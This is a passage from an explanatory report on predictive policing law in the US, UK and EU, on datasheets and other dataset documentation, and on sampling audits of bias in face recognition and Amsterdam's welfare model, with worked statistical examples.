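KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* is the source for why Chicago ended its program. Only 13 of the 38 forces replied to The Markup in 2021, and 11 of those had stopped using PredPol. Just one, in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities.

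Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product. SoundThinking had earlier bought HunchLab, a former rival of Geolitica, so it ended up with the customers of both. It said it had not bought the code behind Geolitica's predictions.

### Use in the United States

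No federal law bans predictive policing, and the main restrictions have come from cities. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, became the first US city to ban the practice. New Orleans followed later that year, and Oakland in early 2021. Each ban binds only that city's own agencies, so it doesn't stop a county sheriff or a federal agency from using similar tools.

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using a network of number-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious. Agents could then ask local police to stop the car, and officers might give a minor traffic violation as the reason. This falls between place-based and person-based prediction, because it uses data on places and journeys to single out a particular driver. It can also produce selective labels, because agents learn nothing about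 the cars they do not search.

Courts can restrict how police use predictions even where no law bans the software. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it expected to offend, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks on them. At least one in ten of those people was a minor. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit by residents and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights.

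### Use in the United Kingdom

Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used tools that assess places. The count includes past use, so it doesn't show how many forces still use such tools.

The UK government wants to expand police use of AI. In August 2025 it announced funding for a crime map of England and Wales that, by 2030, would predict where offences were likely. Its January 2026 plans for police reform included a national centre for AI in policing.

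Campaigners tried to restrict predictive policing through the Crime and Policing Bill. Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed an amendment to ban it, but the House of Commons passed the bill without a ban in June 2025. The bill has since become law as the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Further legislation may follow. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for current and future police technologies. It would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police technologies would also need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The announcement does not mention crime prediction, but its wording is broad enough to include it.

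Testing a crime forecast for bias would be harder than testing facial recognition. A tester can collect photographs of people whose identities are known and count the system's mistakes for each group, but there is no complete list of a city's crimes to check a forecast against.

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union has banned one form of person-based prediction since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act applies when three conditions are met:

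- An AI system assesses a person.
- The purpose is to assess or predict the risk that this person will commit a crime.
- The assessment is based solely on profiling the person, or on their personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A system that predicted whether a man would commit burglary from his age, address, nationality and debts would meet all three conditions. The ban covers selling such a system for this purpose as well as using it.

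The word "solely" limits the ban, so systems that predict reoffending from more than profiling can be lawful. The Act classes these systems, and those that predict who will become a victim, as high-risk, which subjects them to rules on data quality, among other duties. The article also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives who have a witness and a suspect's bank records could therefore use AI to help analyse that evidence.

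Chicago's scores would be difficult to judge under the ban. They profiled people automatically, and an old arrest is not evidence of a future shooting, so police who acted on a score alone would probably be breaking the law. But the scores combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot, and the ban covers only the first. A force could also argue that officers made their own assessment from other facts, though its success would depend on how much they actually considered beyond the score.

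PredPol's kind of forecast largely falls outside the ban because it assesses an area rather than a person. The European Commission took the same view in its February 2025 guidelines on the ban. A force could still break the law if it used an area's forecast to score the people who live there. The Act's list of high-risk police systems also leaves out forecasts about places, so a system like PredPol can avoid the data rules as well as the ban, even though the Oakland simulations concerned this kind of forecast.

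### The arguments for keeping and banning prediction

Supporters of place-based forecasting point out that crime is highly concentrated. A study of Seattle cited by The Markup found that half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Police have too few officers to patrol everywhere, so they have to choose where to send them. A sergeant in Decatur, Georgia, told The Markup that PredPol, combined with officers' own knowledge, helped his department use its patrols more efficiently. Replying about Indianapolis, MacDonald also argues on grounds of fairness that people in places with the most victims would lose most if patrols moved elsewhere.

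Supporters also say that the alternative, human judgement, has biases of its own. The Los Angeles trial found no sign that the algorithm made arrests more biased than analysts did. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, has argued that researchers should try to detect and correct bias in police data before rejecting the data. An algorithm also leaves predictions that outsiders can examine, though The Markup could do so only because of a security lapse.

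The concentration of crime is a good reason to focus patrols but a weaker reason to buy software. Officers in Elgin told their chief that they could make similar predictions from experience, and the one-year hot-spot map in Baltimore performed almost as well as PredPol.

Campaigners for a ban argue that the data cannot support fair predictions. Sacha Deshmukh of Amnesty International UK says the systems "have been built with discriminatory data". Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* argues that heavily policed communities are more likely to be labelled as at risk, which leads to more policing of the same people. It also objects that police action against people who have not committed a crime undermines the presumption of innocence.

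The presumption of innocence is a strong objection to scoring individuals, even if the data were perfect, because an accurate score still describes what similar people have done. It is a weaker objection to forecasting burglaries on a street, which doesn't single anyone out unless officers treat being there as grounds for suspicion. The objection about biased data applies to both kinds of system, though it is much stronger for drug offences than for car theft.

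Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* proposes rules stricter than the present ones but short of a complete ban. The civil liberties group wants binding limits on the data police can put into AI, independent testing before and during use, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. It also wants police to tell people when AI has affected a decision about them and give them enough information to challenge it.

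## What datasheets record and what they miss

Liberty proposes limits on the data that police put into AI, but these would be hard to enforce without a record of where each dataset came from. A datasheet is a structured document that states why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) that every dataset should have one.

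The idea of datasheets for datasets comes from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need these details because two capacitors that look identical in a simplified model can behave differently in a particular circuit. Similarly, two collections of face photographs can look interchangeable until a developer uses one on people it barely covers. The analogy is limited because manufacturers can test a capacitor by international standard methods, but no laboratory test can show what share of a city's crimes a police dataset includes.

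The dataset's creators answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans if a question reveals a problem. The creators then answer the questions on composition and collection once they have the data, those on preprocessing once they have cleaned and labelled it, and those on distribution and maintenance before sharing it.

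Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about a year, partly by trying them on product teams at two US technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them across the other groups. The researchers also worded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

### A datasheet for districts A and B

In the hypothetical city, police observed 40 crimes in district A and 10 in district B. Suppose patrol logs show that officers spent 8,000 hours in A and 2,000 in B. A careful police analyst might fill in a short datasheet like this:

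| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why does the dataset exist? | Officers record incidents for investigations. Nobody designed the file to measure crime. |
| Composition | What does each record represent? | One crime that an officer observed on patrol. There are 50 for the year, 40 in A and 10 in B. |
| Composition | Is this a sample of a larger set, and is it representative? | It is a sample of all crimes in A and B. It is not representative, because crimes that no officer observed are missing. |
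| Collection | How did incidents enter the data? | An officer had to be present. Officers patrolled A for 8,000 hours and B for 2,000. |
| Collection | What chance did each crime have of selection? | Unknown. |
| Preprocessing | Did anyone clean or label the data? | An analyst removed duplicates and matched addresses to districts. |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the data? | Comparing crime in A and B, or forecasting where to patrol, without allowing for patrol hours. |
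| Distribution | Who will receive the data? | The force's analysts and its software supplier. |
| Maintenance | Who updates the data, and how often? | The records office, daily. The patrol hours above are for last year only. |

The patrol hours would be the most useful warning. Officers discovered five crimes per 1,000 patrol hours in both districts (40 in 8,000 hours in A and 10 in 2,000 in B). If crime is equally easy to discover in both, the file is no evidence that A has more crime.

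The analyst could not have written that each district had 100 crimes, because the true number can't be worked out from the counts alone. An answer to the datasheet's question about the chance of selection would let the analyst estimate the true number, but police don't know that chance.

A less careful analyst could give true answers that hide the problem. When asked whether the dataset contains all possible instances, the analyst could write "Yes, every incident that officers recorded", which is correct but would badly mislead someone who wants to forecast crime. The analyst would also have to foresee that someone might train a forecasting model on the file, and Gebru and colleagues accept that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse.

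### Shorter, specialised and machine-readable versions

Other researchers have adapted the idea for particular kinds of data or for readers with less time. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the speakers in a language dataset, the people who labelled it and the variety of language it contains. A developer could learn from one that a collection of "English" speech contains hardly any Nigerian speakers. In practice, this information is often hard to find. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who worked with voice data or similar material and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. They found that the documentation was fragmented and made the datasets hard to compare.

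Dataset nutrition labels, modelled on food labels, summarise a dataset's "ingredients" and add alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms. Data cards also summarise a dataset, but include more detail for readers who want it. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them at Google over two years, working with 12 teams to produce 22 cards (*Data Cards*, 2022). The standard template covers 31 aspects of a dataset. People in their studies complained that transparency documents were hard to understand because the language was dense and assumed too much knowledge. A data card for the police file could put "only crimes that officers saw" at the top, where a city councillor would find it.

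Machine-readable formats store a dataset's description in standard fields that software can process. Two examples are Open Datasheets, from 2023, and Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024. Croissant also describes a dataset's files so that programs can load them. With such a format, a search engine could find every dataset collected after a certain date, and a website could refuse an upload with no collection dates, but neither could check whether the dates were right.

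### Whether datasheets change what engineers notice

The best test of datasheets' effect on readers is a small experiment. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and flag suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs for training the software. Boyd had deliberately unbalanced them, so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

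Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with direct questions about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
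|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In reply to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The person who never raised an issue had not read the datasheet. Of the seven who raised one unprompted, four did so while reading it. Another reader joked through the document until reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in the photographs, then said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." This suggests that disclosing that work has not been done can be useful in itself.

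These results are encouraging but weak. If datasheets made no difference, groups this small would still produce a gap at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 about 22% of the time. Boyd also wrote the datasheet herself and stated in it that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male. Many real creators would be less frank. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

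Everyone without a datasheet had named an issue by the end of the interview, so asking engineers about ethics might have much of the same effect. Participants who noticed a problem disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted to match the US population. Boyd did not have them build anything, so the experiment cannot show whether datasheets lead to fairer models.

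In another study, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues looked at the people who write datasheets. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to answer the 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and then interviewed them again.

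Most participants thought documentation was useful, and one recalled a valuable dataset that nobody could use because its origins were undocumented. But they connected the questions with possible harm to people only after the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. When asked whether there were tasks their dataset should never be used for, five gave some version of "no", and others mentioned only legal or company restrictions. One participant said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," and many answers were a single line despite the efforts to discourage this.

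Heger and colleagues stress that their study was not a fair trial of datasheets. Participants received all the questions at once in a 15-page document, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the questions and answering them in stages. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, has since developed its own template through further pilots. Even so, the results are discouraging when read alongside Boyd's study, because Boyd's readers benefited from a datasheet that was open about the data's faults, and most of the writers in Heger and colleagues' study did not produce one like that.

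### What dataset creators leave out

Public datasets have the same gaps on a larger scale. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. They first presented the work in 2023, so the figures are at least three years old. For each dataset they checked whether its download page contained certain information:

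| Information | Share of datasets that provided it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people had already used the data | 95% |
| Number of records | 90% |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling procedures | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Unsuitable uses | 2% |
| Analysis of the impact on people in the data | 0% |

The missing items are the ones readers need to spot a representation failure. Without the collection period, for example, readers can't tell whether the data predate a change in how hospitals code diagnoses or police define robbery. Rondina and colleagues looked only at the download page, so they counted information as missing even if it was in an accompanying research paper. Their figures therefore understate what the creators documented, but probably not what a hurried user would see.

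The website strongly influenced what the documentation covered. Every dataset on OpenML and UCI had a licence description, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Every dataset on Hugging Face had information about updates, but none on OpenML or UCI did. Creators seem to fill in the fields on the upload form, so a website could probably get many more statements of unsuitable uses by adding a field for them, although some creators would just enter "none".

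*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), a larger study, covers all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 31% had a dataset card with any text in it, but these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. In the cards of the 100 most popular datasets, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

Of those 100 cards, 86 had some text in every section that Hugging Face recommended. The recommended sections did not include a separate heading for unsuitable uses, so a card could have text in all of them and still lack one of the most important warnings.

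More recent figures measure slightly different things, but they give little sign that the problem has gone away:

- **Datasets.** *TEDI* (2025) applies 143 indicators to the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine media such as text, images and sound. It concludes that many of those common in research fall short of minimum ethical standards.
- **Models.** *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examines 100 model cards, the equivalent documents for trained models. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.
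- **Links between the two.** An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the components behind a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) analyses about 98,000 automatically generated inventories, of which 39% contained any information about datasets.

The last figure also suggests that even a thorough datasheet cannot help someone choose a model if the developer does not say which data the model was trained on.

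### Documentation written by AI

Many practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating it, because they want dataset creators to think about their choices while they can still change them.

Language models can already help document datasets. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes using them to extract details from existing documents, such as how creators gathered and labelled the data. *MetaGAI* (2026) tests how well models write complete model cards and data cards from research papers. One of the best, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, invented almost nothing but left out 21% of the information it should have included. All the models did worse on data cards than on model cards, partly because papers tend to include little about privacy, security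 or maintenance plans.

Leaving information out of a data card is usually less dangerous than inventing it, provided that the card shows a blank. If the card drops the heading too, a reader may not realise that anything is missing. The gaps are also likely to be where they do the most harm. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that existing data cards are strong on technical detail but weak on privacy, legal and ethical issues, and limitations, so a model that learns from them or summarises them has little information to draw on for those subjects.

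Even much better language models could not recover a fact that nobody wrote down. Code has the same limit, though several of Heger and colleagues' participants considered it the best documentation of a dataset. The code that produced the police file would show how an analyst removed duplicates, but not that officers had spent four times as long in A as in B. It might be sensible to have software fill in counts, dates and file formats, and a person who knows how the data came about answer the questions on collection and unsuitable uses.

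### What the EU AI Act will require

Articles 10 and 11 of the European Union's AI Act will require some of this documentation for high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The provider must examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination or other harm, especially where the system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take steps to reduce that bias. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation of the whole system before it goes on sale and keep it up to date. The Act's list of what this documentation should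 contain mentions datasheets by name.

| Requirement | How far a datasheet meets it |
|---|---|
| Describe where the data came from and how people selected, cleaned and labelled them | Largely, if the answers are thorough |
| State what the data are supposed to measure | Partly. The questions cover labels, but not directly whether a label is a good proxy |
| Examine the data for bias and reduce it | Only by recording what someone else has done |
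| Use data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose | Only by supplying some of the evidence |
| Document the whole system, including its design, testing and human oversight | Only the part about data |

Datasheets fall short mainly because they describe a dataset in general, while Article 10 requires the data to suit the people and places for which a particular system is intended. A collection of American CVs might have an excellent datasheet and still be unsuitable for a hiring system in Portugal. The provider itself would have to assess whether the CVs suit that system.

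These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will turn the law into everyday procedures.

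Gebru and colleagues noted that dataset creators often cannot look for bias because privacy rules keep them from knowing people's ethnicity or other characteristics. The amendments also address this obstacle. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought time.

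A datasheet for the police file in the example would still be voluntary even in the EU, because the EU's list of high-risk systems does not include those that make forecasts about places.

### Checking, updating and acting on a datasheet

Whether voluntary or compulsory, a datasheet is mostly the creator's own account. Gebru and colleagues say that it is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. They also acknowledge that frank answers could expose an organisation to legal risks or reveal trade secrets, so the organisation has a reason to be vague. A police force under investigation for unlawful stops, for example, would take a risk by writing that its arrest records reflected those stops. The studies of completeness measured only whether questions were answered. Someone has to audit the data to find out whether the answers are true.

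A datasheet can also become inaccurate as its dataset changes. Ten of the 14 practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study chose datasets that grew continuously, although the researchers had asked for ones that rarely changed. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version of a dataset, but concede that their questions need to be modified for data that change very often.

Suppose police in the hypothetical city reverse their patrols, spending 2,000 hours in A and 8,000 in B, and the next year's file contains 10 crimes from A and 40 from B. An analyst who corrects these counts with the patrol hours in the old datasheet would calculate 1.25 crimes per 1,000 hours in A (10 / 8) and 20 in B (40 / 2). B would appear to have 16 times as much crime as A, although the two have the same amount. Without the correction, B would appear to have only four times as much. The datasheet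 for a file that changes daily should therefore link to current patrol logs instead of quoting a figure from them.

Finally, someone has to read the document and have the power to act on it. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that coworkers glance at the team's documentation and then arrange a meeting to ask about it. People who do read documentation may find too little in it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

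In Boyd's experiment, the four participants who considered replacing the photographs altogether all had a datasheet, but none of them had to meet a client's deadline or keep to a budget. An engineer at a police software company might read that the incident file is unsuitable for directing patrols and use it anyway because no other data is available. A police force could make this harder by requiring a named manager to explain in writing, before anyone trains a model, how the project will deal with each unsuitable use listed in the datasheet, though this would only help if the datasheet listed any.

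## What sampling audits measure and what they cannot see

A sampling audit checks who is in a dataset, and how well a model works for each group, against an outside standard. Unlike a datasheet, it doesn't depend only on the dataset creator's account.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor would usually work through five steps:

1. **Name the target population.** For a model that forecasts crime in districts A and B, this is all crime there, recorded or not.
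2. **Choose an outside standard.** This might be a census, a fresh random sample or a survey like the one of crime victims in Bogotá.
3. **Compare shares and coverage.** The auditor checks whether each group has the right share of the data, and whether it has enough records.
4. **Measure errors by group.** This takes cases whose true outcomes are known.
5. **Collect more data or reweight the existing data.** The auditor then repeats the test on new cases.

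Suppose a victim survey finds that A and B each have half the crime, while 40 of the 50 crimes in the police file come from A. An analyst can correct the shares by giving each record a weight:

weight = share of the target population / share of the dataset

Records from A get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and records from B get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Each district then counts as 25 crimes. The correction reduces precision because the 10 records from B now make up half the total. A standard approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 32, so the 50 weighted records are about as informative as 32 equally weighted ones.

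### How many people an audit needs from each group

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 5,000 people chosen at random, and 2% of them, or 100 people, belong to a particular group. The model makes errors on 10 of the 100. The standard error of that 10% rate is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The true error rate may therefore be between about 4% and 16%. For the other 4,900 people, a 10% error rate would have a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points.

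An audit this size can easily miss a serious problem. If the true error rates were 10% for the group and 5% for everyone else, the audit would find no statistically significant difference about half the time. That result would therefore be weak evidence that the model was fair.

Oversampling the group makes the estimate of its error rate much more precise. With 1,000 people from the group and 4,000 others, the standard error for the group falls to 0.9 points, so an observed rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 8% to 12%. The audit would almost always detect a doubled error rate, and the estimate for everyone else would be barely less precise. An ordinary random sample would need 50,000 people to include 1,000 from the group. But to oversample, the auditor has to know who belongs to the group before choosing the sample.

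Testing many groups can make a fair model look unfair. If a model is fair to everyone and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. It makes sense to choose the main comparisons in advance and confirm any surprise on new data.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can look fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose a city has equal numbers of local women, local men, migrant women and migrant men. A model makes errors on 2% of each group for local women and migrant men, and on 18% of each group for local men and migrant women. The error rate is 10% for women, men, locals and migrants.

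Checking every combination of attribute values quickly becomes impractical. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines a combination's coverage as the number of records that match it, and suggests a minimum of around 30, based on a statistical rule of thumb. Two sexes, four age bands, four racial categories and seven kinds of marital status make 2 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 224 full combinations, so having 30 records of each would take at least 6,720 records. One more attribute with ten values would raise that to 67,200.

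An audit of COMPAS, a dataset of 6,889 people with criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published while investigating racial bias in risk scores, found that each category on its own had at least 10 people, but 65 combinations of categories had fewer. That count includes only the broadest gaps, so widowed Hispanic women are not counted separately from widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times, so a model might wrongly learn that all such people reoffend.

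A sample of 1,000 Airbnb properties with 13 attributes had several thousand gaps, meaning combinations of attribute values with fewer than 50 records. That is too many to fill, so Asudeh and colleagues have an expert rule out combinations that are impossible or unimportant. An algorithm then looks for a small set of new records to fill the remaining gaps. One record can help fill several gaps. For example, a record of a widowed Hispanic person over 60 counts towards three pairs of attributes.

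The researchers tested whether gaps matter by training a model on the COMPAS data without any Hispanic women. It was right about fewer than 50% of the Hispanic women in the test, compared with 76% of people overall. Adding as many as 80 Hispanic women to the training data improved the model's accuracy for them, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Most of the gain came from the first 40 or so, which the researchers take as support for the rule of thumb. But the test had only 20 Hispanic women, so each one changed the accuracy for that group by five percentage points.

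A minimum of 30 people may be enough to train a model, but it is too low for measuring errors. An error rate of 10% among 30 people has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

### Gender Shades and its follow-ups

The best-known audit of combined groups, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software that classifies faces as male or female. It found that existing test sets contained few women with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, they were 22 of the 500 people (4.4%).

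The researchers built a new test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type, and about 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women. The researchers tested three companies' products in 2017, and a repeat audit in August 2018 used the same photographs.

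| Company | Error, darker women (2017) | Error, darker men (2017) | Error, lighter women (2017) | Error, lighter men (2017) | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.8 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

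An unbalanced test set would have hidden much of this. IBM's overall error rate was 12.1% on the new photographs. If each group's error rate had stayed the same but the test set had IJB-A's mix of people, the overall rate would have been about 5%.

Photographs from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South African politicians alone, whose photographs were more consistent. Error rates for darker women were still between 24% and 36%.

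The researchers sent the three companies their results in December 2017, before publishing them, and all three released new versions within about seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker women in August 2018. This suggests that being named pushed the audited companies to improve, although there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos to compare with.

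An audit's error rate also depends on which cases it counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while the repeat audit found 17%. IBM had counted only results in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Companies may also fix only the task that auditors test. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. On gender, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was at most half a point for Microsoft and Amazon, which had been audited before, and 19 points for Clarifai, which had not. On age, though, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points, with darker-skinned women served worst. Each group had only 20 celebrities, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

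### Audits of police face searches in 2025 and 2026

UK police search a database of roughly 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, looking for faces from sources such as CCTV. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the search software, made by Cognitec, for the Home Office. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database, but in some circumstances it was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups.

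Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports how often the facial recognition software suggested a match for someone who was not in the database. This false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

The average of 5.5% depends on who was in the test, and implies that slightly more than half of the Black people tested were women. If women were 15% of the Black people police searched for, the average would be about 1.8%, even though the software would be just as unreliable for Black women.

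False positive rates also depend on how close a match the software requires. A stricter setting produces fewer wrong matches but misses more of the right ones. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pushed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. So a bias can persist even after an audit has measured it correctly.

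The Home Office has since bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that some settings give high accuracy with no significant differences between demographic groups. Newer software from the original supplier might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes improvements in later versions for the group with the most errors.

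In 2026 the laboratory tested a system that scans faces in live video. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no statistically significant demographic differences at two of the three match settings. Such results are reassuring only if the test is large, because wrong matches can be rare. If a test of 300 people from a group produces no wrong matches, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

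Testing the software also doesn't show how police will use it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian story about an official inspection published in November 2026. Inspectors found that the custody-photo search was still biased against ethnic minorities. Some users uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence.

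### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam carefully audited a model called Smart Check before deploying it, but a new pattern of bias appeared once it was in use. The city began designing the model in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records and visit people's homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

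The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as applicants' assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity.

The training data did not resemble the people the model would assess. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were also partly subjective.

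Auditors had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
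| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, since it requires true outcomes only for people the model flagged.

No adjustment could have made the groups equal on every measure. In these figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong with their applications. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 19% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong (10 / 53) and 25% of the non-Dutch ones (10 / 40).

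The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

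To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. This differs from the reweighting of districts A and B, because it changes how often each group has a particular label as well as how much each record counts. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. A common method gives each record this weight:

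weight = number of records expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number

| Group | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group has the label. This is a sensible correction if past caseworkers were too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but it hides a real difference if those applicants made more errors. The records alone cannot show which is the case.

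The reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the city's tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

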